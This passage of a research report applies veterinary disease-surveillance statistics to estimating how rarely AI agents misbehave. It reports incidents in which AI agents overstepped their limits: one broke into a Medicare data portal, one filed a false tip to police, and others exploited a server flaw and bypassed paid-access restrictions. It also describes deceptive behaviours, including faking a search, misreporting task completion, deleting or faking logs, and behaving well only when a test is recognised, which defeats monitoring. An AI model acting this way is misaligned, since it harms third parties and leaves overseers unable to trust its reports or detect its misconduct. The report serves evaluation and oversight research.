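The largest forecast error was for *calculator hacking*, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 21 times too low and well below the old rate, although the real rate had more than tripled.

To find the cause, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4, so any difference from the real rate had to come from the simulation rather than the contexts. Most of the largest errors came from the simulation. Without them, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main problem was that they had generated replies with different software from the software that serves users. They have since fixed this.

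That is encouraging, since software is easier to fix than a change in what users ask for. But the direction of the errors also matters for a certificate, and all nine GPT-5.4 forecasts that were wrong by more than a factor of 1.5 were too low. If a developer replays 300,000 conversations, finds no log deletions and allows for another 21-fold error, the upper limit on the deletion rate rises from one in 100,000 to one in 4,800.

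Replayed conversations have a large advantage over invented tests because models seldom take them for tests. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 read whole transcripts and classify each as real use or an evaluation. It labelled 5.12% of the replayed conversations and 5.38% of the real ones as evaluations, compared with 98.9% to 100% of transcripts from ordinary evaluations. GPT-5.2 also mentioned alignment testing in its written reasoning about as rarely in replayed conversations (0.007%) as in real ones (0.018%), compared with 26.8% in a set of tests for scheming.

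In this experiment, however, GPT-5.2 replayed its own conversations. A new model will read earlier replies that its predecessor wrote, and it may detect that they are not its own. The result is good evidence that realistic contexts reduce evaluation awareness, but a developer should repeat the measurement with each new model.

Agents are harder to simulate because they act on files and websites. Running an unreleased agent on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore used a second model to simulate the tools' responses when they replayed about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI staff. At first, a judge model given one real and one simulated run mistook the simulated run for the real one only 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the second model the original run, a copy of the code as it was at the time, a database of past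 tool responses and read-only access to network services. The judge's error rate rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would produce. The judge was based on GPT-5.4, so a stronger model might still be able to tell the runs apart.

At the scale of these experiments, OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviours rarer than one in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million.

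### A version for outsiders

Only developers have access to their models' traffic. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested whether outsiders could instead use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Participants got free access to older ChatGPT models and agreed to the release of their chats. Sheahan and Carroll had five recent OpenAI models write new final replies for about 100,000 of these conversations, then compared the rates of misbehaviour in those replies with the rates in real traffic.

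The old WildChat conversations were still useful for forecasting. In the comparison by Williams and colleagues, forecasts from WildChat were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private traffic. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would do better on a given behaviour 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-5.1 also showed calculator hacking on WildChat prompts at a rate similar to that in real use, even though the conversations long predate the model.

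With 100,000 clean replays, an outsider could put an upper limit of 0.003% on a behaviour's rate in WildChat contexts. Applying that limit to real use again requires a value for the error. Sheahan and Carroll found that 95% of their forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. Multiplying by 11 gives a limit of 0.033%, or one in 3,000. That would be informative about harassment, for example, but it is far above the rates that matter for the worst behaviours.

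The same factor would not be safe to use for agents. For the six behaviours most closely connected with agent work, such as misreporting whether a task is complete, the errors were about 37 times larger than for the rest. Few of the sampled conversations resemble a day-long task with access to passwords. About two thirds have no more than two user messages, and 3% consist of a single greeting.

Outsiders also usually can't see a model's written reasoning, which the graders used to judge some kinds of dishonesty. Without the reasoning, the average error for these behaviours rose only from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold, but the error for concealed uncertainty, where a model presents a guess as settled fact, roughly tripled.

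Public conversations also let researchers compare models from different companies. Sheahan and Carroll replayed 10,000 WildChat prompts through 15 models from four companies and had GPT-5.4 flag any reply it considered misaligned. For the 11 models that also had published scores from Petri, Anthropic's automated auditing tool, the two rankings were almost identical. This is surprising because Petri tests for serious misbehaviour in invented scenarios, while WildChat prompts come from ordinary conversations. Sheahan and Carroll suggest either that ordinary conversations reveal something about serious misbehaviour or that common faults largely determine Petri's scores. If the second explanation is right, a good Petri score is weaker evidence about rare dangerous behaviour than it appears.

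### A disease survey of live traffic

Williams and colleagues preregistered a third hypothesis, that no new type of misaligned behaviour (one outside their list of known types) occurs at or above a threshold of about 0.003% in live traffic after the release of GPT-5.4. Testing it is effectively a disease-freedom survey.

They sampled N ≈ 700,000 conversations from 12 to 26 March 2026. They assumed that their audit would notice any new type that appeared at least ten times in the sample, and that there were at most ten new types. They allowed a 5% chance of missing any type above the threshold, which leaves 0.5% for each of the ten. The threshold θ is therefore the lowest rate that satisfies

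Pr[Binomial(N, θ) < 10] ≤ 0.05/10

The solution is θ = 0.00286%, or about one in 35,000. At that rate, the expected number of occurrences is 700,000 × 0.0000286, or 20, and the chance of getting fewer than ten is 0.5%, which is the allowance for one type.

In veterinary terms, θ is the design prevalence and the surveillance sensitivity is 95%. The audit found no new type, so if the assumptions hold, any new type that exists is rarer than one in 35,000. The table shows how this threshold depends on the assumptions.

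| Assumptions | Expected occurrences at the threshold | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| As registered | 20 | 0.0029% |
| One occurrence is enough for the audit | 5.3 | 0.0008% |
| Up to 100 new types instead of ten | 24 | 0.0034% |
| The audit recognises half the occurrences | 40 | 0.0057% |
| The audit recognises one occurrence in ten | 200 | 0.029% |

Nobody can know the number of new types, but that number hardly matters. The share of occurrences that the audit recognises matters far more. If the audit recognises only half of them and still needs to recognise ten, the sample must contain 40 for it to recognise 20 on average, so the threshold doubles.

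The registered calculation assumes perfect recall: the audit never misses a type that appears ten times or more. The evidence for this assumption comes from one behaviour, calculator hacking, which is the only significant new misalignment that Williams and colleagues know of in this traffic. When they ran the audit retrospectively on a simulation of GPT-5.1, they found that it would have revealed the behaviour. They describe this as limited evidence about sensitivity because it rests on one relatively common behaviour. According to OpenAI, calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 had the highest rate of any misaligned behaviour in the study. An audit that detects the most common fault may still overlook one that appears in only 20 of 700,000 replies.

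One success in one attempt is compatible with any recall above 5%. Recall can also fail in a way the table omits. If the audit cannot recognise some types, perhaps because the model's written reasoning does not reveal them, more occurrences will not help. If this is true of a fifth of all possible new types, the surveillance sensitivity for a new type can't exceed 80%, however large the sample.

The researchers could get a better estimate by inventing unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour and hiding ten examples of each in the sample, as a tester can plant known cases to check a grader.

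A survey of live traffic avoids two of the main difficulties with testing before release, because the contexts are real and there is no test for the model to recognise. But people are already using the model when the results arrive, so the survey can support a decision to keep it in service but not the decision to release it.

The result also applies only to the fortnight and the kinds of conversation sampled. In the earlier models' traffic, the rate of a typical behaviour varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next. Some of that variation may come from updates that OpenAI made between releases, which is another reason not to treat a fortnight without the behaviour in March as strong evidence about June.

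The threshold came from the sample size, not from a judgement about how much misbehaviour people would accept. That is reasonable for a research paper that discloses it, but not for a certificate.

### Waiting for reports

Random samples miss most real use, but people may still notice when something goes wrong and report it. Epidemiologists call the collection of such reports *passive surveillance*. It covers the whole population cheaply, but a case counts only if somebody notices it, reports it and gets it confirmed.

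*Comparative assessment of passive surveillance in disease-free and endemic situation* (Hadorn, Seric Haracic and Stärk, 2008) calculated the value of passive surveillance for brucellosis in sheep and goats. Under this system, farmers are supposed to report abortions to a vet, who takes samples for a laboratory. Switzerland had last had a case in 1985, while Bosnia and Herzegovina had regular outbreaks. To compare the two countries, the researchers imagined a disease-free Bosnia and Herzegovina whose farmers and vets were as alert as they were during the real outbreaks.

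| Step | Switzerland | Bosnia and Herzegovina |
|---|---|---|
| Farmer calls a vet after two or more abortions | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Vet takes samples | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Laboratory test detects the infection | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| All three steps | 0.095 | 0.31 |
| Chance of finding at least one infected flock in a year, if 0.2% are infected | 29% | 76% |

No single step is very unlikely, but multiplying their probabilities shows that fewer than one in ten large infected Swiss flocks would be detected. Hadorn and colleagues assumed that a flock of fewer than 20 animals would have only one infected animal and that a farmer would not call the vet after a single abortion, so infected flocks of this size would never be detected. About 81% of Swiss flocks are that small, compared with 41% in Bosnia. At a design prevalence of 0.2%, Switzerland would have about 46 infected flocks, with a 71% chance that none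 would be detected in a year.

The probabilities for farmers and vets are expert judgements, and one of the researchers supplied the Swiss ones from personal experience. The evidence that alertness changes how much people report is stronger. In the first five months of 2007, Swiss farmers and vets reported three suspected cases of bluetongue, another livestock disease. After an information campaign in June, they reported 24 in four months. After the first confirmed case in October, they reported 61 in November alone. People report least when they have never seen the disease, which is also when the authorities want to treat a lack of reports as evidence that the disease is absent.

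For log deletion, one customer in 50 might notice the gap in the log, and one in ten of those might complain. The support desk might pass half of the complaints to an investigator, who might confirm half of them. With these invented numbers, one deletion in 2,000 would lead to a confirmed report, so about 6,000 deletions would have to occur before the developer had a 95% chance of receiving one.

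A lack of reports can still be informative because deployment involves so many runs. If d is the probability that a case leads to a confirmed report, n runs without a report provide the same evidence as n × d clean runs with a perfect grader. With d at one in 2,000, 100 million runs are equivalent to 50,000, which gives an upper limit of about one in 17,000 on the behaviour's rate. But d is much harder to measure than a grader's sensitivity. If each of the four probabilities that make up d is half its assumed value, d falls 16-fold and the limit rises to about one in 1,000.

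The counterpart to the small Swiss flocks is an agent that replaces the deleted log with a plausible fake, leaving no gap for the customer to notice. For such deletions, d is zero, so a lack of complaints provides no evidence that the behaviour is absent, however many runs there are. Complaints are much better evidence about behaviour that users see and dislike, such as insults or lost files.

Automated monitors can do the first step instead of users. Anthropic tested several on the transcripts of three break-ins by its models at real companies. The classifiers that ship with Claude Fable 5 to block hacking would have stopped all three, which is compatible with a sensitivity as low as 37%. Another classifier, which screens the autonomous actions of Anthropic's coding agent, would have stopped two. A newer kind of monitor, which reviews the model's reasoning after the event, missed the incident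 that worried Anthropic most. The model had wrongly reasoned that its targets were simulated, and the monitor accepted that reasoning, so its failure to flag the incident was not independent evidence that the model had behaved safely.

### Detection delays in 2026

Two incidents from the summer of 2026 show how long a problem can go unreported. Both happened during the developers' own work rather than during customer use, but they affected outside organisations that could have noticed.

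Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the first incident from documents released in the Australian parliament. On 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public data.

| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 12 August | OpenAI has recorded the breach internally by this date | 54 |
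| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency sees the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the vulnerability | 88 |

OpenAI found the breach in a retrospective review of billions of agent runs. Its email about the breach went to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, where nobody noticed it for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office heard of the breach nine days after the email was sent. In late September, the prime minister announced the breach publicly and said that no personal information was believed to have been accessed (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026).

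In the second incident, Anthropic had set Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July, it filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, saying it might have information about an unsolved murder. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. They then found it in the website's records, where it had been marked as spam and never forwarded.

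In both cases the developers told the affected organisations, and neither published account began with a complaint from them. Anthropic also told the organisations affected in the other cases in its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Some of these involved US government websites, and Anthropic notified each agency and described the impact as minimal. These cases included running commands on a server through a software flaw and bypassing restrictions on data that required a fee or an access token.

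Two incidents that no outsider reported are too few to establish how often outsiders notice. Even if they were a random sample, they would be compatible with a reporting probability as high as 78%. They do suggest that a lack of complaints from ordinary customers deserves little weight when an agent's actions affect somebody else. OpenAI had its own records and a security team, yet took up to 54 days to identify the breach. A customer who asked for a summary of medical spending would have received it and had no obvious reason to complain.

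The known delays are also probably shorter than typical ones, because a delay can be measured only after the incident comes to light. One of the break-ins Anthropic investigated took place in January but came to light only in August. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reports that OpenAI took months to discover or disclose two other incidents that it rated "critical".

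When reports are delayed, a lack of reports is evidence about only part of a model's use. Suppose every report arrives exactly 80 days after the event, and a developer cites the first 90 days after a release, with steady use and no reports. Only events from the first ten days could have been reported by then, so the other 89% of the use adds no evidence. In the first 80 days, a lack of reports is no evidence. After a year, about 78% of the use counts.

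A burst of disclosures is equally hard to interpret. OpenAI disclosed six incidents in September 2026 and four more in October. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that the company was introducing a new internal process for reporting safety problems at the time. As with bluetongue in 2007, more reports may mean that people had started looking harder, not that the behaviour had become more common.

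Developers could estimate the reporting probability d from behaviours whose real rate they know. For example, GPT-5.4 used its browser as a calculator in about 35 of every 100,000 replies, or about 3,500 in ten million. If ten million replies led to seven confirmed complaints about this behaviour, its d would be about 0.2%. Log deletion is harder for users to see, so a developer should assume a lower d for it.

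## Combining the evidence with a scenario tree

A developer may have several clean results, from random runs, targeted runs, replayed conversations and a lack of customer complaints, but none strong enough alone. A scenario tree combines them into one surveillance sensitivity. The tree sets out the steps in a single run from the behaviour to its detection.

Meletis and colleagues describe three types of node, or branching point:

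- Category nodes divide the population into groups with different risks.
- Infection nodes give the probability that a unit is a case, which is P\* multiplied by the group's adjusted risk.
- Detection nodes give the probability of each step towards finding the case.

The table shows one random run of an agent that deletes its logs in one of every 100,000 runs. Long tasks with access to passwords make up 1% of contexts and have an adjusted risk of 20. The three detection nodes, with invented probabilities, are that the agent deletes the log in the test as it would in real use (0.95), the deletion appears in the record (0.9) and the grader recognises it (0.7). Multiplying these probabilities gives an Se of about 0.6.

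| | Long tasks with passwords | All other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Share of contexts | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| Adjusted risk | 20 | 0.81 |
| Chance that a run in the group contains a deletion | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 124,000 |
| Chance that the test catches it (Se) | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Chance that a random run is in the group and yields a detection | 1.2 in a million | 4.8 in a million |

Adding the last row gives p, the chance that a random run yields a detection, which is six in a million. The sensitivity of a component with n runs is

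CSe = 1 − (1 − p)^n

and the sensitivity of the whole system, if the components are independent, is

SSe = 1 − (1 − CSe₁) × (1 − CSe₂) × …

When a population is divided into herds, the tree needs one infection node for the herd and another for the animal. To calculate the sensitivity across herds, a vet replaces Se with the probability of detecting the infection within an infected herd. The same method applies to a model run repeatedly in each of several contexts, with contexts in place of herds and runs in place of animals.

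A detection node is easy to leave out. *Evaluation of temporal surveillance system sensitivity and freedom from bovine viral diarrhea*, by Foddai, Stockmarr and Boklund, describes a tree for Denmark's 4,109 dairy herds, which the authorities check every three months by testing the milk in each farm's tank for antibodies. The standard test catches every infected herd in which at least half the milking cows have antibodies, but an infection takes time to spread that far. Ninety days after one persistently infected calf arrived in one herd, the system had a 12% chance of detecting the infection. A test that needs antibodies in 6% of the cows raised this to 44%, even though it is slightly less reliable once a herd reaches its threshold. Without a node for the spread of antibodies, the standard test would have looked better.

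The components of a system may also count different things. *Combining information from surveys of several species* used surveys of up to five animal populations to assess whether three Nordic countries were free of a fox tapeworm, and set a design prevalence for each population. A developer who combines evidence from single replies with evidence from users' whole histories needs one P\* per reply and another per user, and the two have to describe the same situation.

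### Swine fever in Denmark

The method's first worked example was classical swine fever, a viral disease of pigs. In 2005, Danish abattoirs supplied 25,332 blood samples from adult pigs in 3,528 breeding herds, and none contained antibodies to the virus. The tree had category nodes for age and county, because both affect the risk of infection. In an infected herd, 5% of the pigs were assumed to have antibodies.

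| Share of herds infected | Sensitivity of one month's testing | Compared with a representative sample |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.18 | 1.9 times as high |
| 0.5% | 0.63 | 1.6 times |
| 1% | 0.86 | 1.4 times |

If 0.1% of herds and 5% of the pigs in them are infected, as in the first row, one pig in 20,000 is infected. A month's testing covered about 2,100 pigs, and a random sample of that size would include an infected one about 10% of the time. Testing adults, and more herds from the higher-risk region of South Jutland, nearly doubled that chance. In every row, one targeted sample was worth about two representative ones. The advantage looks smaller further down the table only because sensitivity cannot go above 1.

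Denmark later had several streams of samples. In *Assessment of confidence in freedom from Aujeszky's disease and classical swine fever*, Boklund, Dahl and Alban (2013) used a tree to work out which ones the country could cut. In 2008, laboratories tested 37,414 samples for swine fever, taken from sows and boars sent for export or slaughter, boars about to enter boar stations, and nucleus herds, which are at the top of the breeding system.

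With all the streams in place, a year of clean results gave a 98.9% probability that Denmark was free of swine fever. Removing three quarters of the export and slaughter samples reduced this to 96.9%, and also ending the tests in nucleus herds reduced it to 96.3%. Boklund and colleagues conclude that taking fewer samples from sows would have a limited effect and that the nucleus herds add little. That is a fair reading of the percentages, but the two changes together more than tripled the probability that the disease was present, from 1.1% to 3.7%.

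A component can raise the system's total sensitivity only by catching cases the others would have missed. If the rest of the system has a sensitivity of 0.95, adding a component with a sensitivity of 0.45 raises the total by about two percentage points, compared with 45 if it were the only component.

### Six ways to look for bird flu

*Evaluation of effectiveness and efficiency of wild bird surveillance for avian influenza* (Knight-Jones, Hauser and colleagues, 2010) compared six components of a surveillance system. Austria, Germany and Switzerland used the system to look for the H5N1 virus in waterbirds on Lake Constance between 2006 and 2009. The table gives the most likely sensitivity and the cost for an average month between September and April, assuming that 1% of the birds were infected.

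| Component | Sensitivity | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Captive mallards that mix with wild birds ("sentinels") | 0.73 | €7,981 |
| Dead birds reported by the public | 0.30 | €243 |
| Live birds caught in traps | 0.03 | €7,047 |
| Birds killed by hunters | 0.01 | €874 |
| Birds caught by accident in fishing nets | 0.01 | €96 |
| Live swans caught while moulting | under 0.01 | €3,079 |

If the components were independent, all six would have a combined sensitivity of about 0.82, compared with 0.81 for the first two alone. The other four accounted for 57% of the spending but added only about one percentage point. They provided almost no evidence that H5N1 was absent, though they may have been worthwhile for other purposes, such as monitoring milder strains.

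The two best components work well in opposite circumstances. The public can find infected birds only if the virus kills them, while the sentinels can detect the virus only if an infected wild bird survives long enough to infect them. If the virus were deadlier than expected, the sentinels would become less sensitive and the search for dead birds would become more sensitive. Knight-Jones and colleagues note that a system that combines such components keeps its overall sensitivity over a wider range of conditions.

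### Two components for the agent

In the log-deletion tree, 100,000 random runs have a sensitivity of 0.45. A targeted sample of 5,000 long tasks with access to passwords has the same sensitivity, because each of these runs counts as 20 random ones. Each sample would miss the behaviour 55% of the time. If the two are independent, both would miss it 0.55 × 0.55 ≈ 30% of the time, so their combined sensitivity would be 0.70.

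To reach 0.95, the developer needs two and a half times as many runs of each kind, or 250,000 random and 12,500 targeted. Customer complaints are a poor substitute for these extra runs. If one deletion in 2,000 leads to a confirmed report, as assumed earlier, ten million runs in service without a report have a sensitivity of only 0.05, which would raise the total from 0.70 to 0.71.

### When two components test the same thing

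The figure of 0.70 depends on the second component testing new contexts. If it reuses contexts from the first, and the agent either always or never deletes its logs in a given context, a second run can only catch a deletion that the first test failed to detect.

The same problem arises when vets test a farm twice. With 100 farms, a design prevalence of 1% of farms, and two surveillance streams that each catch 60% of infected farms, each stream alone has a sensitivity of 0.45, as in the agent's case. The table shows their combined sensitivity, which is the same as for two tests of 100,000 contexts at a design prevalence of one in 100,000.

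| What the second stream tests | Combined sensitivity |
|---|---|
| 100 other farms | 0.70 |
| The same farms, with independent misses | 0.57 |
| The same farms, with the same misses | 0.45 |

*Demonstrating freedom from disease using multiple complex data sources* includes corrections for this, both for units within a component and for whole components. If misses are independent, the correction follows from Bayes' theorem. A clean result in the first stream lowers the probability that a farm is infected from 1% to 0.4%. Starting from 0.4%, the second stream has a sensitivity of 0.21 instead of 0.45, so the combined sensitivity is 1 − 0.55 × 0.79, or 0.57.

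Another solution is to put all the components in one tree. *Relative Contribution of Each Component of the French Ante-Mortem Surveillance System* (Guétin-Poirier, Rivière and Dufour, 2021) does this for tuberculosis in live cattle. France screens herds periodically, investigates herds linked to an outbreak and tests some of the animals that farmers sell. If the authorities classify a herd as "at risk", they screen it yearly under a stricter protocol and also test animals sold from it. The components therefore concentrate on the same herds, so the combined tree includes the classification as a category node that affects all three. Periodic screening contributed most in infected areas, and testing of sold animals contributed negligibly everywhere.

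Such trees grow quickly because the steps of one component must be repeated under each outcome of another. Ten steps with two outcomes each can produce 1,024 branches. Hood, Barry and Martin (2009), in *Alternative Methods for Computing the Sensitivity of Complex Surveillance Systems*, found that many branches of some trees have identical outcomes, and showed how to prune them using matrix algebra or a *Bayesian belief network*, a diagram in which each uncertain quantity appears only once, with arrows from whatever influences it. In a network for the 100 farms, a farm's true status has arrows to both test results, so a clean result in one stream automatically changes what to expect from the other.

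Hood and colleagues recommend such networks both for calculating a claim of disease freedom and for explaining it in international negotiations. But few people have used them for this. Meletis and colleagues attribute this to specialised software that is hard to use.

### One cause behind every clean result

Components can fail together even if they have no contexts in common. *Sub-national modelling of surveillance sensitivity to inform declaration of disease elimination* (Nightingale, Pham-Minh and colleagues, 2026) builds a tree for polio in Nigeria with two components, reports of children with sudden paralysis and samples of sewage, and treats them as independent. This is partly reasonable, because sewage samples can reveal infections that cause no symptoms. But fighting that kept health workers out of a district could stop both the reports and the sampling at once.

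For a model, the obvious common cause is evaluation awareness. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the agent recognises every test and behaves well in all of them. The two components then have a 70% chance of working as planned and a 30% chance of being useless, so their combined sensitivity is 0.7 × 0.70, or 0.49. In general, if c is the probability that a common cause defeats every component,

SSe = (1 − c) × [1 − (1 − CSe₁) × (1 − CSe₂) × …]

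The table shows what happens as the developer adds components of the same kind, each with a sensitivity of 0.45 if the agent does not recognise tests.

| Number of components | No common cause | 30% chance that the agent recognises every test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.49 |
| 5 | 0.95 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.998 | 0.698 |
| No limit | 1 | 0.70 |

However many tests the developer adds, the sensitivity can't exceed 0.70. A sensitivity of 0.95 is impossible unless c is below 5%.

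Lowering each component's sensitivity doesn't solve the problem if the developer still multiplies the components as though they were independent. Each component has an average sensitivity of 0.32 once the 30% chance is included. Ten independent components with that sensitivity would have a combined sensitivity of 0.98, but the true figure is just under 0.70.

Test recognition would be much less of a problem if the agent recognised 30% of tests independently of one another. Se would fall from 0.6 to 0.42, but the two components together would still reach 0.57, and 43% more runs would bring them back to 0.70. A developer who reports only that the model recognised 30% of tests has not shown which situation applies.

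Clean results also make the common cause a bigger concern. If the agent does delete its logs in real use but both components came out clean, the probability that it recognises every test rises from 30% to 59%. After ten clean components it is over 99%. By then, if the behaviour is still present at P\*, the model almost certainly recognises tests, so another test of the same kind would be nearly worthless.

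Further evidence raises the combined sensitivity much more if it is not prone to miss the behaviour for the same reason as the existing evidence. Adding a third component of the same kind, with a sensitivity of 0.45, would raise the combined sensitivity from 0.49 to 0.58. An equally sensitive component that the model could not recognise as a test would raise it to 0.72. Replayed conversations are the closest option before release, since OpenAI's model rarely took them for tests.

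Components can also fail together for reasons other than evaluation awareness. If they all use the same grader, they all miss whatever it cannot recognise, and if they all rely on one logging system, an agent that can disable the logging can hide from all of them. The developer could use a different grader or an independent record for some of the tests, even a slightly worse one, because it would probably miss different cases.

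### Where the probabilities come from

Branch probabilities can come from records, earlier research or people's judgement, and Nightingale and colleagues used all three. Research indicates that about 0.5% of infections cause paralysis. They assumed that health workers would hear of about 90% of paralysed children, with an uncertainty range of 60% to 99%, and adjusted this by district using reporting rates. Local records showed how often health workers had collected adequate stool samples, and the laboratory test detects about 97% of infected samples. If 85% of the samples are adequate, which is the official target, this component detects only about one infection in 270. Most infections are missed because they don't cause paralysis, and the probability for that step is among those with the best evidence.

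A developer can check the grader and the record by planting deletions, but will have to rely partly on judgement to estimate how often the agent would behave in a test as it does in real use.

Trees usually include a judgement as a distribution rather than a single number. The expert gives a minimum, a most likely value and a maximum, and the analyst fits a smooth curve called a *PERT distribution*, whose average is

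(minimum + 4 × most likely + maximum) / 6

Guétin-Poirier and colleagues used a PERT distribution for the extra risk in herds that had previously had tuberculosis, with a minimum of 1, a most likely value of 2 and a maximum of 10. Its mean is about 3.2, well above the most likely value, because the upper tail is long.

A computer then draws a value from each distribution and calculates the sensitivity, often 10,000 times, to produce a range of sensitivities. For the sentinel mallards on Lake Constance, 90% of the values were between 0.43 and 0.89. A certificate should state the lower end of such a range as well as the most likely value.

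If two components share an input, the computer has to use the same draw for both. For example, suppose the Se of the agent's grader is equally likely to be 0.2 or 1, depending on whether the grader understands how the agent disguises its deletions. The average is 0.6, as before, but the combined sensitivity of the two components is 0.33 when Se is 0.2 and 0.86 when Se is 1, which averages 0.60. Using a fixed Se of 0.6 would give 0.70. Uncertainty about a shared input is another common cause, although a milder one than a model that recognises every test.

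*Sensitivity analysis*, which is unrelated to test sensitivity, shows which branch matters most. The simplest version changes one input at a time. The next table shows this for the agent's two components, using invented ranges.

| Input | Value used | Plausible range | Combined sensitivity over that range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent behaves in the test as in real use | 0.95 | 0.3 to 1 | 0.31 to 0.72 |
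| Adjusted risk of the targeted tasks | 20 | 5 to 40 | 0.53 to 0.83 |
| Grader recognises a deletion | 0.7 | 0.5 to 0.9 | 0.57 to 0.79 |
| Record shows the deletion | 0.9 | 0.8 to 1 | 0.65 to 0.74 |

A developer with these ranges should study how the agent behaves in tests before spending money on a better grader. Improving the record would help least, even if it is the easiest thing to fix.

Knight-Jones and colleagues did a more thorough version, using regression to find which inputs explained the variation across 10,000 simulations. Two virologists had estimated how likely an infected wild bird was to infect the sentinel flock. For visiting mallards, one put the most likely value at 0.5 and the other at 0.9. The model gave their opinions equal weight, and the choice of expert affected the sentinels' sensitivity more than any other input. Averaging the two opinions in advance would have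 hidden the disagreement.

However, the analysis can rank only the inputs that people put in the tree, over the ranges they chose. If an overconfident expert enters a range of 0.94 to 0.96 for the agent's behaviour in tests, that branch will appear not to matter. An independent reviewer should therefore check the ranges as closely as the result. WOAH requires countries to document their assumptions and how these affect the conclusions, and it allows sophisticated statistical analysis only where the field data are good enough to justify it. By that standard, few developers could justify a complicated tree yet, but a simple one would still show where they lack data.

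### Trees and safety cases

Engineers in fields such as nuclear power and railways often justify a system with a *safety case*, a structured written argument that the system is safe enough for a particular use. They start from a main claim, such as "this agent will not cause serious harm by deleting its logs", then divide it into smaller claims and give evidence for each. They might argue that deletions are rare, that a second copy of the log is out of the agent's reach and that staff would notice a missing log within an hour.

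A scenario tree addresses only the first of these claims. It calculates how likely the tests were to find deletions if they occurred at a given rate, but not how much harm a deletion would do or whether a backup would prevent that harm. It also doesn't show that the case definition covers the right behaviour. If the agent can achieve the same result by filling the log with false entries, and the definition covers only deletion, the tree's result will be accurate for deletion but won't account for false entries.

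A safety case can cover all of this, but it doesn't require anyone to calculate how strong the combined evidence is. A developer can list ten clean evaluations in support of a claim, and the list will look much more convincing than a single evaluation. A scenario tree would show that the tenth evaluation added almost nothing if all ten used the same grader and the same kind of artificial task.

Building a scenario tree also means assuming that the behaviour is present and checking whether the tests would have missed it, whereas a safety case is written to support the claim that the system is safe. This makes it easier for the writers of a safety case to overlook evidence against that claim. Good practice is to have somebody else look for flaws in the argument, but that requires a critic with enough time and access.

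Probabilities also combine differently in a scenario tree than in a safety case. In a tree, one successful component is enough to find the behaviour, so adding a component can raise the sensitivity but not lower it. In a safety case, the main claim often depends on all the smaller claims being true. If there are ten smaller claims, each with an independent 95% chance of being true, the chance that all ten are true is about 60%. Some engineers use Bayesian networks to calculate confidence in a safety case, and they have the same difficulty finding defensible inputs.

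The tree is best used as evidence inside the safety case. It supplies the sensitivity for the claim that deletions are rare, and the safety case justifies the tree's inputs, especially the assumption that the components are independent. The required sensitivity depends on the rest of the argument. A sensitivity of 0.49 is poor support for a claim that the agent seldom deletes its logs, but it might be acceptable if the agent cannot reach the second copy of the log, because a deletion would then do little harm.

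## From detection to a probability of absence

The chance that the behaviour is absent depends on both the surveillance sensitivity and how likely the behaviour was to be present before anyone tested. A sensitivity of 95% therefore does not mean a 95% chance of absence.

Suppose developers submit 1,000 agents for testing, and 900 of them delete their logs at the design prevalence. A test with 95% sensitivity catches 855 of these and misses 45. The other 100 agents don't delete their logs, and all of them pass. In total, 145 agents pass, but only 69% of them lack the behaviour. If only 100 of the 1,000 agents had the behaviour, the same test would miss five, and 99.4% of the agents that passed would lack it.

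In general, a clean result can arise in two ways. Either the behaviour is absent, which has a probability of 1 − prior, or it is present and the tests miss it, which has a probability of prior × (1 − SSe). The two add up to 1 − prior × SSe. The probability of freedom is the first as a share of the total:

probability of freedom = (1 − prior) / (1 − prior × SSe)

| Prior probability that the behaviour is present | SSe = 0.5 | SSe = 0.8 | SSe = 0.95 | SSe = 0.99 |
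|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95% | 98% | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| 50% | 67% | 83% | 95% | 99% |
| 90% | 18% | 36% | 69% | 92% |

If the prior probability that a model has the behaviour is 5%, the probability of freedom is 95% before any testing. A regulator who asked for only a 95% probability of freedom would therefore require no testing from a developer who used that prior.

"Freedom" here means that the behaviour is rarer than P\*. For Danish dairy herds, Foddai and colleagues used a design prevalence of 0.2% of herds for the probability that the infection was rare, and 0.02% for the probability that it was absent. The lower figure is less than one of the country's 4,109 herds, so ruling it out rules out infection altogether. A model has no fixed number of runs, so a lower nonzero rate is always possible.

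The formula also assumes that a "free" model always passes. If P\* is one in 10,000, an agent that deletes its logs once in 10,001 runs counts as free, but it is about as likely to fail the tests as an agent exactly at the limit. The formula works only if there is a gap between the rates at which the behaviour counts as present and those at which it counts as absent. Infections create this gap by spreading, but for a model someone has to assume it, for example by assuming that the rate is probably either above one in 10,000 or below one in a million.

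### Evidence that ages

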